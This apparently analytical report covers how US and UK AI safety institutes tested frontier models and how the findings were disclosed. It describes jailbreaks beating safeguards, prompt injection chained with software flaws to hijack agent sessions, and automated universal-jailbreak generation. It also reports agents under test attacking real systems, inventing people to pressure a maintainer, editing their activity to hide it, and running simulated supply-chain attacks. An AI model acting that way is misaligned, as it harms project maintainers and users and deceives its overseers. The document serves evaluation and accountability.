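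Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government replied on 30 October, withholding all 30 relevant records in full. The accompanying index does show that the framework exists as a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July. No later release is known.

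The government withheld the document partly under the national security exemption, which applies to classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The seven pages may repeat the classified threshold, or officials may have classified the document later. Either explanation could justify removing some passages, but the government maintained that it could not release any part separately. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds.

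Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, naming the partners cleared to receive a covered model early. So officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The government withheld these messages partly as confidential commercial information, because it had drawn the partners from customer lists companies had submitted.

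The framework was supposed to contain the confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for government testing. While it stays secret, the public cannot find out whether a developer may block officials from reporting a problem, or whether officials choose not to report it.

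## The joint pre-deployment reports of 2024

In late 2024 the two institutes tested two unreleased American models together and published a long technical report on each. Anthropic released the first model, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 October, and the institutes published their report on 19 November. OpenAI released the second, o1, on 5 December, and the institutes published their report on 18 December. Both models are now out of date and their scores don't show what today's models can do, but the reports are still useful as a record of how the institutes worked and how much they were willing to publish.

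At the time, the American body still had its original name, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI).

### Access and method

Earlier in 2024 the institutes had agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and model access, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. In practice each institute ran its own tests, and they worked together on methods and interpreting the results.

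In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI say only that they had access for "a limited period". They do not describe the connection, but the published tests needed only black-box access, since staff sent the model text and acted on the text it returned. Anthropic also gave US AISI a non-public version of Sonnet that does not refuse harmful requests. US AISI used it to grade other answers automatically, because an ordinary model might have refused to read them. The institutes published no capability scores for this version.

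US AISI and UK AISI (2024) again had "a limited period of access" to o1, this time to an early version that lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public release. The model often made mistakes when calling software tools or formatting its output, so the institutes adapted their own software to help it recover. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

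The procedure was similar both times. Staff first tested the model on a separate set of practice tasks and checked the results for signs that a technical fault was lowering its performance. They adjusted prompts and software, then ran the full set of tests. With o1, faults remained after the first full run, so staff made more repairs and ran all the tests again.

In many of the tests, the model acted as an agent. The institutes' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its actions so far. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it in an isolated environment and added the output to the record. This cycle repeated until the model finished or reached the step limit.

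The institutes also tested models that were already public, so that readers could see whether the new one could do anything more. They compared Sonnet with its previous version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet. In the first report, the institutes tuned their agents mainly for Anthropic's models, which could make Sonnet look better than the other companies' models. They did this to avoid underestimating a new model's ability to do harm.

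### The main scores

The table gives the main results, with one standard error where the institutes printed it as a number. The standard error is roughly how much a score would typically differ if the testers had picked a different set of similar tasks. Each hacking score is the share of tasks the model solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | Run by | Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
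|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% ± 8 | 35% ± 8 |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level | UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, "apprentice" level | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning programs | US AISI | 57% ± 7 | 46% ± 5 | 48% ± 4 | 49% ± 7 |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

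Allowing ten attempts is realistic for a hacker who can tell immediately whether an attack has worked, but it produces higher scores than allowing only one. Sonnet succeeded in only 26.5% of its individual attempts at the American challenges.

### Hacking

Both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find hidden text. US AISI took its 40 challenges from Cybench, a public collection drawn from professional-level competitions. UK AISI used 15 challenges from a public competition and 32 that experts had written privately. Private challenges are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

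UK AISI's reviewers rated each task by the skill it needed, with "apprentice" meaning one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. Sonnet's 36% at this level means it solved five of 14 tasks, one more than the previous Sonnet. With so few tasks, one standard error is about 13 percentage points. On US AISI's challenges, the best reference model solved 14 tasks and Sonnet solved 13, a gap that US AISI said was smaller than the measurement error.

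The British staff also tried helping Sonnet with tasks it had failed. On one task, it found two of the three security flaws but could not exploit the third, even with extra hints. On another, the staff gave it the right strategy and part of the code, but it still could not write a working attack. The trials were few, but they suggest that Sonnet needed more than a little help to complete the tasks it had failed.

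The two institutes' results for o1 differed, and either set alone would have been more misleading than both together. On the American challenges o1 solved 18 tasks, including every task that any other model had solved, while the best reference models solved 14. If o1 and one of those models were equally able, and each task on which they differed were a coin toss, o1 would come out ahead on all four about one time in sixteen, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Every other model had failed three of the tasks, all in cryptography, and o1 solved one of these in all ten attempts. On the British challenges o1 did slightly worse than Sonnet at both levels, although UK AISI considered most of the differences to be within the margin of error.

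No model in either report solved an American challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

### Biology

The trade news service MLex noted in *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) that only American results had appeared for biology. US AISI and UK AISI wrote in their technical report on Sonnet that UK AISI was withholding its biology results for the time being, and they repeated this in their report on o1. UK AISI therefore had findings on both models. It gave no reason for withholding them, but it may have asked about more dangerous work than US AISI did.

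US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. It chose five of the eight categories, totaling 1,166 questions, and compared the models with PhD-level biologists. Sonnet did significantly worse than the biologists on planning DNA cloning, laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. It did about as well as they did on reading tables. It did slightly better on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when US AISI gave it a programming tool with biology software, roughly equivalent to the tools the biologists had.

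In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy said the results on biology and safeguards raised "alarming questions". The biology result was narrower than that phrase suggests. Sequence questions reward computation, which software does well, and US AISI said it had tested ordinary research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons. The stronger lesson was that anyone who tested Sonnet without tools would have underestimated it.

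For o1, US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the models had been eliminating wrong options as well as working out right ones. But the new format also counted near misses as failures, such as an answer of 380 where the answer key had 379. US AISI said it remained uncertain how o1's biological abilities would translate into real-world risks.

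### Software and AI development

US AISI gave the models machine-learning programs to improve. It scored them on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% matched the best human result. Sonnet's average of 57% was well above the previous version's 46%, but US AISI did not find the difference statistically significant. (The report's summary gives the second figure as 48%.)

US AISI tested Sonnet again for the second report, as a reference model for o1, which provides an accidental check on these numbers. Sonnet averaged 49% this time, even though US AISI had raised the limits on steps and doubled the attempts from five to ten. The December average covers eight tasks instead of nine. On those eight tasks, Sonnet had averaged 58% in November, so its score fell about nine points in a month, mostly through chance or changes in the test setup. Most of the gaps between models in the two reports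 are no bigger than that.

UK AISI set tasks ranging from fixing faulty servers to answering questions that required web browsing. It acknowledged that in the Sonnet exercise it had run some tasks fewer times than planned and might have counted some technical faults as failures by the model.

The faults in the early version of o1 may have mattered more. On one group of tasks that involved unreliable external tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. A newer model is unlikely to have lost that much ability, so the low score is probably due to the version and setup the institutes had.

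### Safeguards

The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. US AISI tried variants of publicly known jailbreaks, and UK AISI tried public and private ones. UK AISI's requests included a private set about criminal activity, which it wrote in consultation with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

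Both institutes routinely got past the safeguards. Some attacks that had worked on the previous version of Sonnet worked unchanged on the new one. US AISI and UK AISI's public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, describes these results as consistent with earlier research on other companies' models. It also notes that the institutes tested only the safeguards built into the model, and that a developer can prevent misuse in other ways.

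This was the least ambiguous finding in either report. It did not depend on small differences between scores, and UK AISI staff checked samples of the automatic grades by hand. But most of the tests measured whether the model complied without checking whether its answers were accurate, so the finding did not establish how much harm the answers could do.

### What the institutes left out

Apart from the British biology results, the reports' main omission is the exchange between the institutes and the companies. The institutes gave each developer their initial findings before release, but they did not publish those findings in their original form or say how the developer responded. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic changed Sonnet's safeguards after learning that they failed, or whether UK AISI gave the companies the biology results that it kept from the public.

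The institutes did not describe the terms of their access in any more detail than its duration. They did not mention any confidentiality agreement or say whether the companies had read or changed the text before publication.

The institutes also withheld test content, which is easier to justify because publishing it could aid misuse and spoil later tests. They gave the attacks on Sonnet labels such as "Known Attack #1" instead of printing the prompts, and described only a few of the private hacking tasks.

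US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* also omits expert opinion. The institutes said that specialists from the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security had helped US AISI. The cybersecurity specialists read transcripts of the hacking tests and commented on how realistic the tasks were and how the models might do in real attacks. The institutes published the scores but not those comments, from which readers could have learned more about the actual danger.

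US AISI and UK AISI published enough detail for readers to catch mistakes. In the o1 technical report, the model's apprentice-level score is 46% in the summary of hacking results but 36% in the detailed results and in the separate online summary. The lower figure is probably right. Readers could not have noticed the error if the institutes had said only that o1 had "some hacking ability".

### Comparison with the developers' system cards

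Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for the new Sonnet mentioned the joint tests but gave none of their results. The addendum and the joint report rarely use the same tests, so comparing them line by line mostly shows what each party chose to disclose.

| Subject | US AISI and UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Scores on 87 challenges | Better at "certain types" of challenge; no scores |
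| Biology | American results on laboratory questions | Better knowledge and skills; no scores |
| Software | Similar to or better than reference models | 49% on a public coding test, up from 33% |
| Safeguards | Jailbreaks routinely worked | Slightly less harmful output in red-teaming; no jailbreak success rate |
| Overall verdict | None | No need for the next level of protection |

The public learned most about the safeguards. Anthropic did disclose that the new Sonnet correctly refused 89.2% of toxic requests in a standard test, down from 96.4% for its predecessor. But that test used ordinary requests, not jailbreaks, so a reader of the addendum alone would not have known that a determined user could routinely get around the refusals.

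Anthropic left OpenAI's o1 models out of its tables, saying they are hard to compare with ordinary models because they compute for a long time before answering. The institutes included o1-preview in several tests, and Sonnet did not clearly beat it at hacking.

Anthropic's most important safety claim was that Sonnet did not need the stronger protections that the company's policy reserves for more dangerous models. The institutes neither confirmed nor disputed this. They did not compare their results with Anthropic's thresholds, and they do not say that they saw the unpublished test results behind the claim. Under the definition used here, their report is an evaluation and not an attestation.

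OpenAI (2024) disclosed more in its system card for o1, including scores for many of its own tests and results from METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems. It said the two institutes had also tested the model, and that their results were "not included in this report".

| Subject | US AISI and UK AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Ahead of reference models on American tasks, not on British ones | "Low" risk; 13% of professional-level challenges, against 16% for o1-preview |
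| Biology | American results on laboratory questions | "Medium" risk; can help experts plan to reproduce a known threat |
| AI development | Level with the best reference models | Roughly level with o1-preview on coding; behind it on machine-learning contests |
| Safeguards | Not tested | Scores on several sets of jailbreaks |
| Deception | Not tested | Examples and rates from Apollo Research |
| Overall verdict | None | "Medium" risk |

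The two accounts differ on hacking. OpenAI found o1 comparable to or worse than o1-preview, while US AISI found it better, with the extra successes all in cryptography. Both findings can be right, because the two organizations used different challenges and OpenAI tested a nearly finished version with its safeguards in place. US AISI's result does not overturn the "low" rating, because OpenAI based that rating on the ability to carry out real attacks, and the challenges o1 solved were fairly short. But the gain in cryptography was new information, since a reader of the system card would have concluded that o1 was no better at hacking than o1-preview.

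In one case, OpenAI and US AISI gave o1 almost the same test, using 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols from the same public set. US AISI kept the questions as multiple choice, while OpenAI made them open-ended and had 19 scientists with PhDs answer them for comparison. Both found that o1 did worse than experts. This is the closest either joint report comes to independently confirming a developer's safety result.

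The company told the public considerably more about biological weapons than the governments did. Its experts compared the model's answers to sensitive questions with those of human specialists, and it disclosed that a version without safety training often did better. The institutes published nothing comparable. UK AISI may have had such evidence, but it withheld its findings.

### Whether the access was too shallow

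The institutes largely agreed that a short test of an unfinished model, through a text connection, cannot rule out dangerous abilities. They wrote in both reports that the results should not be taken as a sign that a model was safe or suitable for release, and that users would probably find techniques the testers had missed. UK AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities.

METR's experience with o1 shows how large the problem could be. OpenAI reported that METR had tested an earlier version of the model and seen a significant improvement after adapting its software to it. Even then, METR estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model used the tools incorrectly. METR had not received information about the tool formats OpenAI had used in training. A page or two of OpenAI's documentation would have helped, as would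 more time.

The tests were also limited by design. The institutes spent far less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it. Most of the British hacking tasks were at the two lowest skill levels, and none required the skills of a state-backed team. The easier tests still give some reassurance, because a model that fails most apprentice-level tasks is unlikely to rival such a team, but only if it failed because it lacked the ability.

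US AISI gave each model up to 100 steps per hacking challenge. Cutting the limit to 50 would have lowered Sonnet's success rate by less than one percentage point, so US AISI thought that raising the limit might not help much. But o1 kept solving tasks after the other models had levelled off. The AI Security Institute's later work on computing limits suggests that such caps can greatly affect results.

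Deeper access would not have fully shown what o1 could do. OpenAI had all the access it wanted and still described its own results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. But OpenAI could also train special versions of the model and run tests throughout development, which narrows the gap between what testers see and what a skilled user might eventually achieve.

The objection applies much less to the positive findings, such as the broken safeguards and the solved cryptography challenges, which hold however limited the access was. The two reports are therefore fairly good evidence of the capabilities that testing found, but poor evidence that the models lacked others.

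### After December 2024

The institutes ended both summaries with plans to expand their tests in further exercises. They kept testing American models, but no later joint report on one is known to match these in form and detail. The next detailed accounts of their joint work with a developer came from the companies, as CyberScoop reported in 2025. Access for both institutes is also no longer certain. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a September 2026 report that Anthropic had launched a major model without first giving it to the British institute.

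## The 2025 disclosures on testing safeguards

The joint reports of 2024 did not say how the developers had responded to the institutes' findings. In 2025 the developers began to describe their responses to findings on newer models. OpenAI did so briefly in a system card in July. On 12 September, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a fuller account of how the institutes had attacked its safeguards, what the institutes found and what the company changed. UK AISI published a short companion post, dated 13 September on its website, and NIST issued a statement about CAISI's part on 25 September.

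Together these texts form a joint disclosure, in which a company describes a government body's tests of its product, and the government body publicly confirms the work and refers readers to the company's account. The disclosure is only loosely joint, because each organisation wrote its own text and the companies supplied nearly all the detail.

### What the institutes tested and found

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a separate exercise with each institute. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with both, without specifying which institute found which flaw.

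| | OpenAI and CAISI | OpenAI and UK AISI | Anthropic and both institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Security of ChatGPT Agent | Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Constitutional Classifiers, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Non-public material | Early access to the product | Prototype safeguards, models with guardrails removed, internal policy, the monitors' reasoning | Prototype safeguards, unprotected models, design details, known flaws, live filter scores |
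| Problems reported | Two | More than a dozen | Five types, no total |
| Worst consequence described | An attacker controls the session and impersonates the user | Malicious content passes without triggering moderation | Harmful requests escape detection entirely |
| Time to fix | One business day | Not given | Not given |

ChatGPT Agent browses the web and operates software on a user's behalf, so a flaw in it can expose whatever the user has logged into. CAISI studied the product early and later attacked the released version. Its staff found two conventional software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. They then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI itself, and the combination worked about half the time. It allowed remote control of a user's session, which is serious even though OpenAI gave the flaws no severity rating and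 said that they were exploitable only "under certain circumstances".

OpenAI did not say how many attempts the 50% figure was based on. Five successes in ten attempts would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. This uncertainty matters less for users than it seems, because an attacker who can make two independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

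UK AISI began working with OpenAI in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. For its biological safeguards, OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, uses automated monitors to check inputs and outputs, and has staff ban accounts that persist. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests instead of one. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. They met roughly once a week.

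OpenAI wrote that some of the institute's reports led to product fixes, some to changes in enforcement and some to further training of its filters. It did not say whether every report led to a change. In its July system card for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had reported seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and said it had patched them all. It has not explained how these seven relate to the dozen or more reports it counted later, but the later figure covers a longer period and probably includes less serious flaws.

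According to the July card, the institutes tested the biological safeguards with "specific queries provided by OpenAI". Using the company's list makes it easier to agree on what counts as a failure, and the testers don't have to write new dangerous questions. But the testers could miss a weakness that affects only requests not on the list.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic listed five kinds of weakness as examples:

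- prompt injection, in which hidden instructions trick a model;
- a universal jailbreak that evaded standard detection;
- harmful requests in coded form;
- harmful content disguised in ways tailored to Anthropic's defences;
- an automated system, built by the testers, that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

The developer said it had patched the first vulnerability. The second led it to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards, which suggests a deeper problem than a missing filter rule. For the third and fourth, it reported improving its filters.

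Of the three exercises, Anthropic's came closest to giving testers the information they would need to attest to a developer's safeguards. Anthropic shared safeguards reports and a record of vulnerabilities it already knew about, so the testers could in principle have compared its public claims with its private knowledge. Neither institute published such a comparison.

There is some evidence that deep access helped. FAR.AI, a private research group, spent 80 hours attacking GPT-5 from the outside. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the group found no jailbreak that evaded every layer and still produced high-quality answers. UK AISI, which could read the monitors' reasoning, found a jailbreak that evaded every layer. The institute also had months to learn the system, so access may not explain the whole difference.

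### Who vouches for each claim

The institutes said very little in their own names. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute in-depth access, "including non-public tooling and safeguard details", and says that AISI's experts work with developers to find vulnerabilities. It gives no findings or numbers and refers readers to the companies' websites for the rest.

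The American statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), goes slightly further. NIST says that CAISI worked with both companies to identify security issues, and that the company posts describe "concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations". The US government has therefore stated publicly that the improvements were real and that CAISI's work led to them. NIST did not repeat the number of flaws, the success rate or the repair time.

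All of those figures rest on the companies' word. So does the most important judgement in either post, that OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger during the collaboration. OpenAI reports this secondhand, as "UK AISI's view". It would have been an attestation if UK AISI had published it, because the institute had seen the unpublished design and attacked it repeatedly.

The post's account of UK AISI's opinion is probably accurate, since the institute recommended the post to its readers and its staff would have noticed an invented opinion. In December 2025 the institute reached a similar conclusion in its own name. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes significant progress in some systems' safeguards, particularly against biological misuse, and gives Anthropic's classifiers and one of OpenAI's training methods as examples of the extra layers behind that progress. This supports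 the general claim, but UK AISI did not say how much any named company had improved.

Outsiders cannot check some of the claims. OpenAI says CAISI found two flaws and that it fixed them within one business day, but does not say whether CAISI repeated the attack afterwards. The British exercise gives better evidence that the repairs worked, because each round of changes led to another round of attacks. OpenAI also does not say how long the two flaws had existed in the released product or whether it looked for signs that anyone else had used them, and only its own records could show either.

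### Who chose what to disclose

Neither company said how it chose its examples or whether the institutes had read the drafts. The differences between the posts suggest that each company decided for itself what to disclose. OpenAI gave a count for each institute and one repair time, while Anthropic gave no totals and no dates. If the institutes had set the terms, they would presumably have asked both companies for the same facts.

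The focus on biological misuse also favoured the companies, perhaps unintentionally. It is one of the most heavily defended areas, and UK AISI found that models were often much easier to jailbreak in other areas. Someone who read only OpenAI's account of its work with UK AISI could conclude that all its safeguards had improved as much as the biological ones.

OpenAI had also been selective in August. In its passage on government testing, the GPT-5 card says that both institutes evaluated the model's hacking, biological and chemical capabilities and its safeguards, but it describes only UK AISI's findings on safeguards. The passage mentions that CAISI tested the model under a "newly signed, updated agreement" but doesn't report what CAISI found.

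### Flaws that remain open

The September posts could have disclosed an unfixed flaw, because OpenAI had disclosed one a month earlier in the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI wrote that one of UK AISI's jailbreaks "evades all layers of mitigations and is being patched". The public learned that the flaw existed but not how to exploit it.

OpenAI added that anyone developing this jailbreak would have set off numerous warnings and eventually lost their account. It had some evidence for this from earlier tests of ChatGPT Agent, when it sent two days of testers' traffic to its enforcement staff, who banned every active tester. But OpenAI had switched off account bans for UK AISI, so the institute's attack did not test the claim. A person who obtained a finished jailbreak could also skip much of the trial and error that sets off the warnings.

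OpenAI did not say in September whether it had blocked that jailbreak. It wrote that finding attacks that beat the full system took sophisticated techniques towards the end of the work, which implies that UK AISI was still finding them. Anthropic came closer to admitting an open flaw. It said that testers had "recently" produced an effective universal jailbreak with their automated system, and that it was using the result to improve its safeguards, but it did not claim to have blocked the jailbreak.

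A joint disclosure can include unfixed flaws, but the format makes it easy to omit them. If an institute reports 15 flaws and the company repairs 12, a post about those 12 looks the same as one from a company that was told of only 12 flaws and repaired them all.

The flaws missing from the public record are also likely to be the worst. A company can correct a faulty setting in a day, but a weakness in a filter's basic design may take months to fix, and some weaknesses may have no known fix. A public record of repaired flaws therefore overrepresents those that are easy to fix. Anthropic's redesign is a partial exception, since the company disclosed a problem that had required major work.

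Neither company published how many reports it received, how many flaws it repaired, how many of those repairs the institute retested, or how many flaws remained open after a set period such as 90 days. These totals would have helped without giving attackers anything useful.

### Whether the tested company should tell the story

The first reason for this format is that describing a flaw before it is repaired puts users at risk. Software security has long handled this through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and publishes after the repair. On 2 September 2025, UK AISI published a post, written with the NCSC, on adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards.

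The companies also disclosed things the institutes had not, notably the terms of access and their own reactions to the findings. Some of these disclosures were unflattering. OpenAI told customers that an attacker could have taken over their sessions, though it had little to gain from doing so except credit for fixing the problem quickly.

Having both parties on record also adds some discipline. If OpenAI had made up the one-day repair, people at CAISI might well have known, and the company would have risked a relationship it values. This protects readers against outright falsehood but much less against selective emphasis and omission, since an institute is unlikely to publicly dispute a company's account for leaving out a less serious flaw.

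The case against is that the company under test chose the evidence and wrote the conclusions. In ordinary software security, whoever finds a flaw is usually free to publish their own account of it, and often sets a deadline for publishing whether or not the manufacturer has fixed the flaw. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally allows 90 days. Neither institute announced a deadline or published technical findings alongside the company posts.

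Even a complete and honest list of repairs would not tell users what they need to know, which is how long a capable attacker would take to find the next flaw. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that once OpenAI had repaired what the testers found, readers could no longer tell how difficult that would be. The repairs changed the system, so the old results no longer describe it.

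UK AISI has published that kind of figure, though not for named products. Its December report compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first one's biological safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the second required a new universal jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. If the institute had published such a figure for ChatGPT Agent in September, readers could have judged OpenAI's claim of improvement for themselves.

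The GPT-5 card combines two parties' knowledge better than the September posts do, because readers can more easily tell which statements rest on METR's tests and which on OpenAI's word. The card puts METR's conclusions about the model next to a table of the assumptions METR relied on and OpenAI's assertions in support of each. One assertion is that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results.

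### Similar disclosures in 2026

The nearest known successor is a passage in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published in July 2026. UK AISI again tested OpenAI's safeguards over several rounds, with access to the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the company's policies and live feedback from its filters. This time the results OpenAI described concerned hacking. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every round up to the launch, including some that let the model carry out long tasks such as discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The jailbreaks often took testers only hours to find and appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact.

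OpenAI said that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" but that UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. This disclosure is more candid than anything in the 2025 posts. Readers can infer from it that the underlying weakness probably remains, and roughly how much effort an expert needs to exploit it.

OpenAI said that it had mitigated "all findings" from four private testing organisations before launch, but did not say the same about UK AISI's findings. It reported that the success rate of the best attack from its own automated search fell from 10% to zero after further changes. It gave no such figures for UK AISI's attacks, so some of them may still have worked on launch day.

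The public learns of UK AISI's expectation through OpenAI, as it did of the institute's "view" in 2025. In the same card, OpenAI summarises METR's evaluation and directs readers to METR's full report, where they can check the summary. OpenAI mentions no equivalent report on UK AISI's safeguard tests.

As of late October 2026, the AI Security Institute's website lists no later post with a title like that of the September 2025 post, though a companion post could have appeared under a different title. The institute did publish related work in its own name, such as an automated technique, introduced in February, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

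Some disclosures in 2026 dealt with failures of the testing itself. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. Such an admission is more credible because it can embarrass both parties, but it does not show how well the safeguards on a public product work.

Anthropic departed from the 2025 arrangement by launching Mythos 5.1 without British testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* contrasts the launch with the access the company had described a year earlier. The institute could still find flaws after the launch, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before anyone used the model.

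## Which results are published, anonymised or kept back

In 2025 the companies supplied most of the public detail about the institutes' safeguard tests. The institutes also publish their own results, sometimes naming the model and sometimes pooling several models without names, but often they publish nothing. UK AISI has mostly named models when the subject was hacking or misbehaviour by AI agents. All of CAISI's known reports since mid-2025 have been about Chinese models.

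### Named results on hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from general release because of its hacking ability. UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* the same month. On expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

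Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office IT section, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack such equipment.

The institute cautioned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that its tests did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The institute's figures are useful corroboration of Anthropic's public claim that the model was unusually good at hacking. They are an evaluation rather than an attestation, because the institute did not say whether the results of Anthropic's unpublished tests agreed with its own.

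On 30 April UK AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) presented this as a sign that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts, which is too close to GPT-5.5's result to rank the models.

The shorter challenges don't settle the ranking either. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5 an average of 71.4% on the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. But the institute had put Mythos Preview at 73% earlier in April, perhaps using different tasks or a different setup. The difference between its two scores for Mythos Preview is larger than the gap between the two models.

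Named results also go out of date quickly. On 13 May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By then, anyone relying on the April post would have underestimated the model.

The newest result in this series comes from UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December. The institute built The Last Ones with a route for the attacker to find. It planted no such route in Zero Energy, a harder simulation, and put the network's design through a security review. Both OpenAI models, tested with their hacking safeguards switched off, still broke in.

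A developer may not mind these results being published, even if they alarm the public. A high hacking score is a warning, but it also helps promote the model as powerful, and for Mythos Preview it supported the company's stated reason for holding the model back. An institute that publishes such scores has therefore not yet shown that it would publish results a developer wanted to hide.

### Named results on misbehaviour

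A better test of the institute's willingness came on 28 July 2026, when UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They found that AI agents under test had been acting against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in early August, names the models responsible.

The institute ran seven models on a hacking challenge 122 times in total. Staff counted 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code,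 and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

By these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These are not reliable estimates of how often the models normally misbehave. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. The institute had also given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by permitted means.

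The account is more credible because it embarrassed two companies whose cooperation UK AISI needs, as well as the institute itself, which admitted that it had not monitored the test as it ran. But the institute could hardly have kept the incident secret, because a project maintainer had already dealt with the malicious code and GitHub had to help clean up. The report is therefore weaker evidence that the institute would volunteer an equally bad finding that outsiders could not discover.

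UK AISI did publish a finding of that kind in September. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) describes testing OpenAI's new model before release to see whether it would behave as the agents had in July. This time another AI model simulated the whole environment, so no command reached a real system. The testers asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a hacking evaluation, but it carried out unauthorised attacks, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

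OpenAI had little reason to want this published, but the institute named the model, compared it unfavourably with the company's earlier products and released a technical report. Its post appeared on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI published the model's system card. Outsiders could not have repeated the test exactly, because the institute had again switched off filters that stay on for the public.

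UK AISI had named models in its alignment tests before. On 26 November 2025, two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, AISI published a post about its tests of Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and what it called "a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5".

### Results without names

UK AISI published its first technical results in May 2024. It had tested five leading models on hacking, chemistry and biology, their ability to act as agents, and their safeguards, but it identified the models only by colour. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but readers could not compare that finding with any company's claims about its own model.

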